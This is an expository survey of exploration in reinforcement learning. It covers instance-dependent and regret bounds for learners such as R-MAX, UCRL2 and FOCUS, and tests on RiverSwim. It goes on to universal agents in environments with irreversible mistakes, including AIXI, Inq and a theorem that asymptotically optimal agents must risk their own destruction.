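Instance-dependent bounds replace S, A or ε with quantities that describe the particular MDP. The myopic exploration gap is one such quantity, used for ε-greedy learners. For R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues give the learner an upper limit on the value of each state-action pair in advance, instead of using 1/(1−γ) for every pair. This reduces one factor of SA in the bound to the number of pairs whose limit is no more than ε below the best achievable value in that state.

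For example, suppose a robot on a large grid has been given the goal's location and the direction each action points, but not the locations of the walls. The goal gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ = 0.99. Twenty steps from the goal, on open ground, the best achievable value is 81.8. An action that points away from the goal adds at least two steps to the trip, so the robot can calculate beforehand that the action's value is at most 80.2. With ε = 1, that state-action pair drops out of the count. Where walls force a detour, the best achievable value is lower and more pairs remain in the count.

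A bound of this kind can explain why a learner was fast, but it is less useful for predicting how long to run one, because it depends on the optimal values, which nobody knows before learning. Strehl and colleagues' bound also keeps another factor of S for estimating the transition probabilities, unless each state-action pair has few possible next states.

Kawaguchi (2016) reports in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* that worst-case methods, applied directly, make learners explore so much that they collect little reward for a long time. Researchers therefore tend to tune the parameters in their experiments until the learner performs well, but the proof then no longer applies. In Kawaguchi's test on a chain of five states with γ = 0.95, two learners with PAC guarantees did reasonably well only with settings that made the guarantees meaningless. The largest possible value in that test is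 20, so a guarantee of coming within 20 of the optimum holds for every policy.

He proposes a more limited optimism. After n tries of a pair, his learner plans as if the next h tries would all lead to the best possible state. This can shift an estimated probability by at most h/(n+h). With h = 8 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0008, while a confidence interval shrinking as 1/√n would still be about 0.01 wide. The learner therefore stops exploring much sooner, and it did better than the others on the chain. However, it is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as it could with the best model that h more samples per pair could produce, which may be well below the true optimum.

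### The cost of planning and counting

Step counts also exclude computation. R-MAX has to solve its whole model again as pairs become known. The standard method, value iteration, repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every pair. One sweep takes up to S²A operations, or 10^13 for a million states and 10 actions. By Strehl and colleagues' formula, about 460 sweeps bring the estimates within 1 of the model's true values at γ = 0.99. Solving the model once could therefore take nearly 5 × 10^15 operations, though far fewer if each pair has only a few next states.

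Replanning after each of the 10^7 pairs would multiply this further. Strehl and colleagues point out that the learner can wait to replan until every action in a state is known, because the state's highest estimate stays at 1/(1−γ) until then. This reduces the number of plans from SA to S. Jin and colleagues' learner doesn't plan. It changes one table entry per step, so its computing time doesn't grow with the number of states, and it stores SAH entries instead of S²AH.

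All these learners also have trouble when states rarely repeat. Suppose someone puts 50 lamps in the robot's corridor, each of which switches on or off at random at every step. The lamps don't affect the rewards, but the robot observes them, so the three rooms become about 3.4 × 10^15 states. After a billion steps, the robot has tried fewer than one in a million of the state–action pairs. Almost every state it enters is new, and all its actions there have the value 10, so R-MAX chooses between them by its tie-breaking rule. The robot is still wandering this way after visiting each room many times, although it could have learned the best policy in eight steps without the lamps.

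The theorems still hold in this corridor because the number of steps is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states doubles with each lamp. Kearns and Singh noted that their results don't cover state spaces so large that a learner has to generalize from one state to another. A camera image has far more possible values than 50 lamps, so deep learners need substitutes for exact counts, which are described in the section on Atari games.

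## UCRL2: learning without resets

R-MAX's guarantee compares the learner with the best policy from its current state, so it doesn't count the reward lost by wandering far from the good states. For a learner that runs without resets, this can be most of what it loses by exploring. For example, a program that schedules jobs in a factory can't return to the start after a bad experiment, so it has to work its way back to a good state.

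The usual measure for such a learner is the average reward, which is the total reward over T steps divided by T, as T goes to infinity. The three-room robot's best average is 1 per step, which it earns by staying in C. Neither the discount factor nor the two unrewarded steps from A to C affects this average. Regret after T steps is T times the best average, minus the reward the learner has collected.

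### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use an MDP's diameter, D, to measure how hard it is to get around. The diameter is the largest average number of steps needed to get from any one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

The robot's corridor has a diameter of 2, and a combination lock with 50 positions has a diameter of 49. If one room in a building has a door that opens one time in a million, the diameter is at least a million, even if the room contains nothing of value. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

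The diameter matters because an experiment can take the learner into a bad part of the MDP, and returning may take up to D steps. If D is infinite, there may be no way back. The section on irreversible mistakes covers this case.

### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2, the learner that Jaksch and colleagues propose, is optimistic like R-MAX, but it uses all its data and has no fixed threshold for calling a state–action pair known. It works in episodes, although nothing resets between them. In each episode it does the following:

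1. For every state–action pair, it estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities from all N tries so far.
2. It forms a confidence set of all MDPs close to these estimates. At step t, the mean reward may differ from its estimate by at most √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2N)). The differences in the transition probabilities, added up over all next states, may total at most d = √(14S ln(2At/δ)/N).
3. It finds the MDP in this set that allows the highest average reward, and a nearly optimal policy for it.
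4. It follows that policy until it has tried some pair as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

UCRL2 finds the most favourable MDP with a version of value iteration that chooses the transition probabilities along with the actions. For each pair, it adds up to d/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest value and subtracts the same amount from the states with the lowest values.

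Because an episode ends only when a count doubles, the learner has time to carry out its plans. If it replanned at every step, it could repeatedly set out for one end of the corridor, switch plans in B, and turn back without collecting anything. The doubling rule also keeps the number of episodes small. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the first 10^11 steps contain at most about 260,000 episodes.

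### Where the diameter enters the bound

Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps in a communicating MDP is at most

34 · D · S · √(A T ln(T/δ)).

UCRL2 must be given the states, the actions and the range of the rewards, which is 0 to 1 here, but not D. R-MAX and E3, by contrast, take as input the time an optimal policy needs to come close to its long-run average reward. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that the guarantees for those two algorithms translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

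The proof relies on the true MDP lying in the confidence set with high probability. When it does, the best average reward in the optimistic model is at least the true optimum, apart from a small planning error. The learner's regret per step is therefore at most the difference between the average reward its policy would earn in the model and the reward it actually earns.

Most of this difference comes from errors in the transition probabilities. If the model moves a probability of d/2 from bad next states to good ones, it overestimates the value of what follows by at most d/2 times the difference in value between the best and the worst state. That difference in value can't exceed D, because the learner could get from the worst state to the best one in D steps on average, losing at most 1 per step on the way.

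The errors add up over time. After N tries of a pair, d is proportional to √(S/N). Summing 1/√N over all the tries of one pair gives about 2√N. The sum over all pairs is largest if the learner spreads its T steps evenly over the SA pairs, which gives about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D and √S and dropping the constant factor gives D·S·√(AT).

### The lower bound

No learner can do much better in its dependence on T. For S and A of at least 10, D at least 20 log_A S and T at least DSA, Jaksch and colleagues show that for every learner there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least

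0.015 · √(D S A T).

A two-state example shows why the square root of D appears. The learner gets no reward in state 0 and a reward of 1 per step in state 1. Each action moves it to the other state with probability 1/D, except for one action in state 0 that has a slightly higher probability, 1/D + x. Always choosing that action in state 0 raises the average reward by about xD/4. An event with probability 1/D has a variance of about 1/D, so recognizing the better action takes on the order of 1/(Dx²) tries of each action. If the better action is one of SA candidates in a large MDP, a learner with T steps can't detect an x much smaller than √(SA/(DT)). For x near that size, missing the better action loses about xD/4 per step, or about √(DSAT)/4 over T steps.

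Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), which is about 316 when D = 100 and S = 1,000.

In this example, the upper bound is uninformative until T is very large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner's regret can exceed T. Without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below T only when T exceeds D²S²A = 10^11, which takes about three years at a thousand steps per second. With the constant of 34, the logarithm and δ = 0.05, it takes about 4.5 × 10^15 steps, or more than 140,000 years. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.1 per step takes about 10^18 steps by Jaksch and colleagues' formula. The lower bound is also weak. At 10^11 steps it implies an average loss of at least about 0.00005 per step, so the theorems leave almost the whole range from 0 to 1 possible.

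If the best policy's average reward exceeds that of the next best by g, UCRL2's expected regret eventually grows only in proportion to D²S²A ln(T)/g. Jaksch and colleagues also extend UCRL2 to an MDP that changes a limited number of times. They make the learner discard its data and start again at growing intervals, which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

### RiverSwim

RiverSwim is a standard test for such learners. A swimmer starts at the left end of a chain of six states. The swimmer can move left with the current, which always works, or right against it, which often fails. Only the right end gives a large reward.

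The exact numbers vary, but suppose that swimming right from the left end works with probability 0.6. From the four middle states, it moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.35 and back with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves the swimmer in place. At the right end, it keeps the swimmer there with probability 0.6 and otherwise the swimmer drifts back one state. Swimming right at the right end earns a reward of 1, and swimming left at the left end earns 0.005. Always swimming right then earns about 0.43 per step on average, and the longest trip, from left to right, takes 14.7 steps on average. With δ = 0.05, UCRL2's bound falls below the trivial limit of 0.43T only after about 2.4 billion steps.

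Experiments show differences between learners far sooner. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) compared UCRL2 with a learner called PSRL over 10,000 steps of RiverSwim. At the start of each episode, PSRL draws an MDP at random, according to each MDP's probability given the data, and follows the best policy for the one it draws. PSRL did much better than UCRL2, although its regret bound is of a similar order. Its bound is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it holds on average over PSRL's initial probability distribution of MDPs, while UCRL2's holds for each communicating MDP.

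The gap between theory and experiment has two causes. One is that the proof adds up worst cases. It assumes that the learner spreads its steps evenly over all state-action pairs and that every error in the transition probabilities confuses the best state with the worst.

The other is that UCRL2 really is slow, because its confidence sets are so wide. The sum of differences between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2. At step 10,000 on RiverSwim, with δ = 0.05, the limit d stays above 2 until the learner has tried a pair about 285 times, so the set excludes no transition probabilities before then. Even after 1,000 tries of swimming left at the left end, all with the same result, the model can still give the next try a 53% chance of landing at the far right. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi and colleagues, 2010) points out that on RiverSwim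 the learner must find out that no action leads directly from the first four states to the sixth. The paper's variant of UCRL2 measures the distance between probabilities differently and had lower regret than UCRL2 on RiverSwim over 20 runs.

Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, report that UCRL2 and its variants go through a long initial phase before any learning is visible, which makes them impractical even for moderately sized state spaces. Their version, UCRL3, uses a separate, tighter confidence interval for each next state and largely ignores next states that are improbable given the data. This makes the initial phase about ten times shorter.

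UCRL3's regret bound partly replaces D with a local diameter, the longest trip between states that can directly follow the current one. On RiverSwim with the numbers above, these states are neighbours, and the local diameter stays below 7 however long the river is. The ordinary diameter grows from 14.7 with six states to 78 with 25.

### When some states can't be reached

In a weakly communicating MDP, the diameter can be infinite even though nothing valuable is out of reach, as in the corridor where the robot can leave A but never return. UCRL2's bound is then vacuous, and the learner can fail. Suppose C gives a reward of only 0.5 per step, and the robot starts in B, knowing that room A exists. It never observes A, so its most favourable model assigns A a reward of 1 per step forever. The confidence set always allows some small probability of reaching A. Because the average reward does not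 depend on how long the trip takes, any positive probability makes the trip look worthwhile, and the robot never stops searching for A.

The span of the optimal bias function avoids this problem. The bias of a state is the total reward that an optimal policy gains or loses by starting there, compared with earning the best average at every step. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias, so it measures how much the starting state matters. In the ordinary corridor, a robot that starts in A instead of C misses a reward of 1 on each of two steps, so the span is 2. In the corridor where the robot can't return to A, the span is 1.8, because the robot can collect 0.2 on its way out.

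The span never exceeds the diameter and can be much smaller. In the lock with 50 positions, a learner that starts at the last position instead of the first opens the lock 49 steps sooner. The best average reward is 1/50 per step, so this head start adds 49 × 1/50 = 0.98 to its total reward. The span is therefore about 1, while the diameter is 49.

*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) uses the span to limit optimism. One version of the learner is given an upper limit on the span and rejects every MDP in its confidence set whose optimal bias has a larger span. This rules out MDPs in which a very rewarding room takes the robot extremely long to reach, because such a room would make the span very large. The regret is of order span·S·√(AT), even if the diameter is infinite.

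However, nobody has found an efficient way to compute REGAL's plans. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit et al., 2018) solves this problem with a learner called SCAL, which keeps all the MDPs in the confidence set but considers only policies whose bias span stays within the limit. Its regret bound has the same order as REGAL's. Both learners need this limit in advance.

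### The price of not knowing the span

A second paper by Fruit and colleagues (2018), *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example of what can go wrong without that knowledge. A learner in state x can take a safe action with a reward of 1/2 per step, or an action that gives no reward but leads with probability ε to a state where it can get a reward of 1 per step. The best policy is to keep trying the second action if ε is positive, however small, but if ε is zero, each try forgoes a reward of 1/2.

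After n failures, ε could still be around 1/n. If it is, a learner that gives up after n tries will often miss the better state and lose 1/2 per step from then on. A learner that keeps trying loses reward on those tries when ε is zero. Fruit and colleagues prove that a learner that isn't given the span cannot both be efficient for every positive ε and have logarithmic regret when ε is zero. In their experiment with infinite diameter, SCAL, which was given a limit on the span, had logarithmic regret. Their new learner, TUCRL, had no such limit, and its regret grew as √T.

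Later work removed the extra factor of √(span·S) from the main term of the regret. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, were the first to reach the best possible order, √(span·SAT). Their learner, EBF, must be given the span and has no efficient implementation. PMEVI-DT, published in 2024, runs efficiently without being given the span, but its bound reaches this order only after an extremely large number of steps.

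*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) greatly reduces that number. Its learner, FOCUS, approximates the average reward by discounting with γ = 1−1/T. The bonus it adds to each estimate depends on how much the value of the next state varies. FOCUS also limits the difference in estimated value between any two states. The table compares these learners for S = 1,000, A = 10, and a span and diameter of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. It includes γ-UCB-CVI, a 2025 learner that also uses discounting. The last column gives the number of steps after which the regret bound has the best possible order.

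| Learner | Regret bound | Must know the span | Efficient to compute | Steps to best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D·S·√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| REGAL | span·S·√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| SCAL | span·S·√(AT) | yes | yes | never |
| γ-UCB-CVI | span·S·√(AT) | yes | yes | never |
| EBF | √(span·SAT) | yes | no | 10^45 |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | 10^160 |
| FOCUS | √(span·SAT) | yes | yes | 10^12 |
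| FOCUS without the span | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | 10^14 |

A bound can be useful before it reaches the best order, once it falls below the trivial limit of T. This happens after about 10^11 steps for UCRL2 and about 10^9 for FOCUS if it is given the span. Without the span, FOCUS's guarantee starts only at about 10^14 steps. FOCUS is also "efficient" only in a generous sense, since by Zamir and colleagues' count it needs on the order of S³A² operations per step on average, or 10^11 in this example.

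Some of the extra regret from not knowing the span is unavoidable. When the span is known, the part of FOCUS's regret bound that doesn't grow with T is of order span·S²A. Zamir and colleagues prove that this part must grow with the square of the span if the learner doesn't know the span. Their proof uses two MDPs with very different spans and shows that no single learner can have the better bound in both.

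FOCUS also has lower regret on easy problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret in a deterministic MDP with known span is of order span·S·A, however long it runs. For the lock with 50 positions and two actions, that is about 100, while R-MAX fails 50 times on the same lock.

### Learning from a simulator

The diameter and the span matter even to a learner that never has to travel. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study a learner with a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action on request. It takes the same number of samples from every pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. In a communicating MDP, its average reward is within ε of the best after on the order of

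S A D ln(SA/δ) / ε²

samples, and it doesn't need to know D. If it knows a limit on the span, it can use that to choose a discount factor for its calculations, and the span then replaces D in the formula.

Zurek and Chen also prove matching lower bounds for learners that fix their numbers of samples in advance, which settles both rates for such learners up to constant factors. The constants are large, though. For D = 100, S = 1,000, A = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^8 samples before constants and logarithms, and close to 10^13 with the constants in the theorem.

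D appears here for the same reason as in the two-state gamble. When moves between good and bad states are rare, a tiny error in their probabilities changes the long-run average a lot. A simulator greatly reduces the extra samples a learner needs when it doesn't know the span. Zurek and Chen report that earlier methods match the span-based rate, up to logarithmic factors, without being given the span.

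### Q-learning for average reward

Without discounting, the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer works. The proof relied on γ shrinking the largest error each time the Bellman equation was applied, and with γ = 1 that error needn't shrink. The Bellman equation for average reward also has infinitely many solutions, because adding the same number to every entry of a table that solves it gives another solution. The shift doesn't affect the choice of actions, which depends only on differences between entries.

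In *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, Chen and Nanda (2025) therefore ignore errors that are the same in every entry of the table. They prove what they describe as the first finite-time bound on the final table of an average-reward Q-learner that follows a single trajectory. After k steps, the mean squared error is of order 1/k, up to logarithmic factors.

Here, unlike with discounting, the step size for each pair must depend on how often the learner has tried that pair. Even when the differences between entries are all correct, each update raises an entry on average by the step size times the best average reward. If all pairs share one step size, frequently updated entries rise faster than the others, which distorts the differences. Chen and Nanda prove that such a learner generally doesn't converge to any correct solution. A step size inversely proportional to a pair's number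 of tries corrects for this, because the entries for rarely tried pairs then change by larger steps.

Their theorem also requires the Bellman equation to shrink the differences between errors. This holds if the possible next states of any two state–action pairs overlap with positive probability. The slippery floor meets this overlap condition because every two pairs overlap by at least 10%. The robot's ordinary floor does not, because *back* in A leads only to A and *on* in C leads only to C. RiverSwim also fails it, because swimming left at the left end and swimming right at the right end share no next state.

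RiverSwim is hard for several other learners that don't estimate transition probabilities. *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) compares some of them on the six-state version. Two methods, MDP-OOMD and POLITEX, rely on the assumption that the MDP is ergodic under every policy. RiverSwim violates this because a swimmer who always goes left never leaves the left end. Neither method's regret grew more slowly than T. An optimistic form of Q-learning has a guarantee for weakly communicating MDPs, but it did clearly worse than the paper's own learner, EE-QL. EE-QL matched the best model-based learners while using less memory.

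## Universal learners in environments with irreversible mistakes

The regret bounds for UCRL2 and its successors assume that no mistake can permanently lower the average reward the learner can still earn. Without this assumption, no learner can guarantee low regret, and the proof needs only two small environments.

### Two doors

A robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a room that gives 0, and the robot can't leave either room once it enters. The good room is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. The environments are otherwise identical, so the robot has to choose a door before it can learn which environment it is in.

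If the robot chooses left with probability q, its expected regret after T steps is (1−q)T when the good room is on the left and qT when it is on the right. The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the worst-case expected regret, but the robot still loses half of the available reward on average.

Experience may not help a learner avoid an irreversible mistake, because the critical choice can come after a million steps of something unrelated. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, builds an environment that replays a given history and then gives a reward of 1 forever after one particular action and 0 forever after any other. He uses it to show that Pareto optimality is an empty requirement for learners that may face any computable environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment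 and better in at least one. But if another policy acts differently after some history, there is an environment that replays that history and then rewards only the original policy's action. The other policy does worse in that environment, and since this argument works for any two policies that differ, every policy is Pareto optimal.

### Optimality from wherever the learner is

Low regret is too strong a requirement for general environments, so theorists usually settle for asymptotic optimality, which compares the learner with the best policy from its current history. The environment can be any computable one, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Its states need not recur. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent earns a reward when its latest action correctly indicates whether the current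 step number is prime.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced a strong and a weak form of the standard. The strong form requires the gap between the learner's value and the best achievable value to go to zero, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's running average. Values here are multiplied by 1−γ so they lie between 0 and 1.

In the two-door example, every learner is strongly optimal from its second step, like the robot in the pit. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem but think it is unavoidable when mistakes can be irreversible.

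Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) show in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* when asymptotic optimality limits regret. They call an environment recoverable if the value an agent loses by behaving as badly as possible for t steps, then switching to the best policy, goes to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on the discounting, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps for any learner whose expected gap in value from the best policy goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate at which regret per step shrinks.

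Recoverability is a strong condition when γ is constant, and even the harmless three-room corridor fails it. At γ = 0.9, the worst behaviour leaves the robot in A, where the best achievable value is 0.81, while the best behaviour leaves it in C, where the value is 1. This difference of 0.19 persists while γ is constant, but it shrinks if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time, because the two-step walk back to C then matters less.

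### Exploring forever, but ever more rarely

A strongly optimal learner must eventually stop losing reward to exploration, yet can never be sure that it has explored enough. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, at least if the discount function is computable.

The example has two actions, *up*, which gives a reward of 1/2, and *down*, which gives 0. At γ = 0.9, taking *down* three times in a row lowers the learner's value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36. A strongly optimal deterministic learner must therefore stop doing this after some step T. A second environment is identical until T, but after T, three *downs* in a row unlock a reward of 1 per step. Unlocking it has a value of about 0.73. The learner never takes three *downs* in a row after T, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and never discovers the higher reward.

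Random choices avoid the problem. As with GLIE exploration, the probability of exploring can go to zero slowly enough (for example, as 1/t) that the agent still explores infinitely often.

No deterministic policy that a program can compute is even weakly optimal in every environment. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 only for an action the program doesn't choose. The policy gets no reward there, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, remark that a small change to this argument also rules out strongly optimal computable policies that make random choices. Engineers can therefore run the universal learners only approximately or for smaller classes of environments.

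Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal learner for deterministic environments and constant γ. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list of all computable deterministic environments that fits its history. At step i, with probability 1/i, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about ln i steps. The bursts keep getting longer, so they eventually become long enough to contain any plan that matters at the given γ.

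Exploratory steps are also very rare, making up only about 100 of the first million. Opening a two-action combination lock with ten positions takes about 2,000 random moves on average, and this learner needs about 10^27 steps to make that many.

### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

Three better-known learners also handle random environments. Each starts with a prior probability for every environment in the class and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

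Thompson sampling works like PSRL, the learner that did well on RiverSwim, but it draws from all the environments in its class instead of from finite MDPs. It follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, and then draws again. The probability it assigns to the true environment never goes to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment. If it draws an environment that offers more reward than the true one, it tests this by acting to get that reward.

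Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best value goes to zero. But Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it sticks to its plans. In their counterexample, a better room may open two steps away at some unknown time. In the environment where the room never opens, the learner still sets out for it infinitely often. Halfway there it would do better to turn back, but it carries on, and at γ = 0.9 its value is then at least 0.045 below the best. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later list it as weakly optimal, but they cite this same paper as their source.

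BayesExp mostly takes the action that looks best, but it explores in a burst when the expected information gain is high enough. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities after and before an observation. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than time.

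Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal if its horizon stays bounded, as it does for constant γ. For every length m, it finds the m-step "expedition" with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it follows that expedition with probability proportional to the gain, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)).

Cohen and colleagues prove Inq's optimality from the fact that the total information it can expect to gain is finite. If the probability of following m-step expeditions stayed above some fixed level infinitely often, Inq would complete infinitely many of them and gain infinite information in expectation, contradicting this bound. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero. As it does, Inq's predictions about every course of action of a given length become accurate, so it can pick the best one.

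Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, so its value stays close to the best even halfway through one, but it seldom finishes. At each step, it chooses a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is below one in 10^30. Other choices may happen to produce the same actions, but the proof doesn't rely on them.

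In practice, the approximate versions do much better than that. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids with a single source of reward and no traps. All three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling on a 20-by-20 grid. In such grids, though, exploring well just means visiting new cells.

### Why AIXI and ε-greedy fall short

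AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. It gives every computable environment a prior weight that falls with the length of the programs that compute it, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a simpler Bayesian agent at γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "0 forever" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i.

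At the start, the uncertain action has a 1/4 chance of working at once, and trying it is worth 0.5875, versus 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never makes one. If the action in fact starts working at step 1,000, the agent loses 1/2 per step from then on.

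A bad prior can stop exploration from the first step. For any computable deterministic policy, Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives nearly all its weight to environments where any deviation from the policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the corridor, a robot with such a prior could assign 99% probability to the hypothesis that leaving A gives a reward of 0 forever. Staying is worth 0.2 and leaving at most 0.01, so the robot stays. As long as it does, that hypothesis and the alternative predict the same observations, so the 99% never changes.

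AIXI is still rational by its own standard, which is to maximize expected value under its prior. Leike and colleagues give an example where that standard looks better than asymptotic optimality. A bandit has one arm known to pay 1−ε and n other arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which arm pays 1, so there are n possible environments. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that sticks to the known arm loses 1 over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling loses about 50 because it searches for the perfect arm.

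ε-greedy fails for a different reason. In a finite MDP, the learner keeps returning to the same states, so ε can depend on the number of visits. In a general environment, an opportunity may come up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Suppose pressing a button at one of those steps unlocks a reward of 1 per step. With two actions and ε = 1/t, a learner that prefers the other action presses the button at step 2^k with probability 1/2^(k+1), and it has a 58% chance of missing every opportunity. A slower schedule would find this button but could miss one that works even more rarely, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A constant ε would find both, but it never stops losing reward.

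### The destruction theorem

Leike and colleagues observed that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it leads to high reward. Cohen and colleagues proved a more general version that covers any event, including the agent's own destruction.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The results also rely on the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value does not approach 1, the highest possible value. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For a weakly optimal agent, either the event happens or the situations where it is accessible stop making up a positive share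 of all steps.

The agent therefore either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second situation "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world that lost this power would also lose many others.

The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must follow every computable course of action infinitely often if the situation for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent followed one only 1,000 times. Another computable environment behaves identically until the agent follows that course for the 1,001st time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never discovers this, so its value there stays below 1 while the best achievable value is 1 whenever the situation recurs, which contradicts strong optimality. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least p each time, its chance of surviving N tries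 is at most (1−p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such a possibility.

### Testing the theorem

The No Heaven assumption is mild, but the corridor with the pit violates it. A robot that stays in C receives the maximum reward of 1 forever, so nothing it could discover would be better and it has no need to try the pit. If the reward in C is 0.9 instead, the theorem applies, and because the pit is always two moves away, the robot falls in with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues report that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even where a heaven exists, so all three would fall in with either reward. An operator could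 create a heaven by promising the agent maximum reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that this basically amounts to freezing its policy.

The word "incapacitated" is stronger than the definition supports. If the nth attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.1/n², that probability eventually falls below any fixed p, so destruction formally becomes inaccessible. Yet every attempt could still destroy the agent, which has about an 84% chance of surviving infinitely many of them. An agent whose surroundings become safer quickly enough may therefore be neither destroyed nor incapacitated in the ordinary sense of the words.

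The proof only rules out the agent surviving forever while the danger remains within reach. Like other guarantees about the limit, the theorem doesn't restrict how long the agent survives.

The argument depends most on requiring optimality in every computable environment. To meet this requirement, an agent must allow for the possibility that the 1,001st jump off a cliff leads to paradise. A designer who can rule out such environments in advance doesn't need an agent that tries everything. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in light of their result.

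### Exploring only where return is possible

One approach is to restrict exploration to what the agent can probably undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, consider only policies that keep the agent able to return with at least a chosen probability. Finding the best exploration policy under this constraint is NP-hard, so they use a stricter constraint that is easier to compute with. This keeps the safety guarantee but may rule out some useful exploration.

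In the corridor with the pit, such a robot would refuse to take *back* in B if it believed that A probably has no exit. It needs that belief beforehand, because a robot that knows nothing about A can't tell a pit from an ordinary room, and the only direct test is to go in.

The restriction also rules out irreversible improvements. Suppose the robot starts in A, where *back* lets it stay and collect a reward of 0.2 per step, and *on* leads to B with no way back. Leaving would be worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9, but a robot that must always be able to return stays in A forever. Such a robot would also never open either of the two doors, and if waiting outside gives no reward, it does as badly as a robot that chose the wrong door.

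### Learning from a mentor

An agent can learn about dangers without testing them if someone else already knows where they are. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let a mentor decide what to do. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret stays finite, even in an MDP with traps. The mentor must also avoid the traps, since the agent may copy any action it sees the mentor take.

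If a mentor picks the best action only one time in 20, the agent needs 20 mentor decisions in a state, on average, to see that action. This is manageable in a corridor with three rooms. But with the 50 flickering lamps from the section on R-MAX, almost every state is new, so the agent would have to ask the mentor at almost every step.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments where states needn't recur. It has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Most of the time it takes the action that looks best, and it never explores on its own. Instead it defers to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by watching. With a bounded horizon, and if the mentor's true policy is among those it considers, two results hold with probability 1:

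- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
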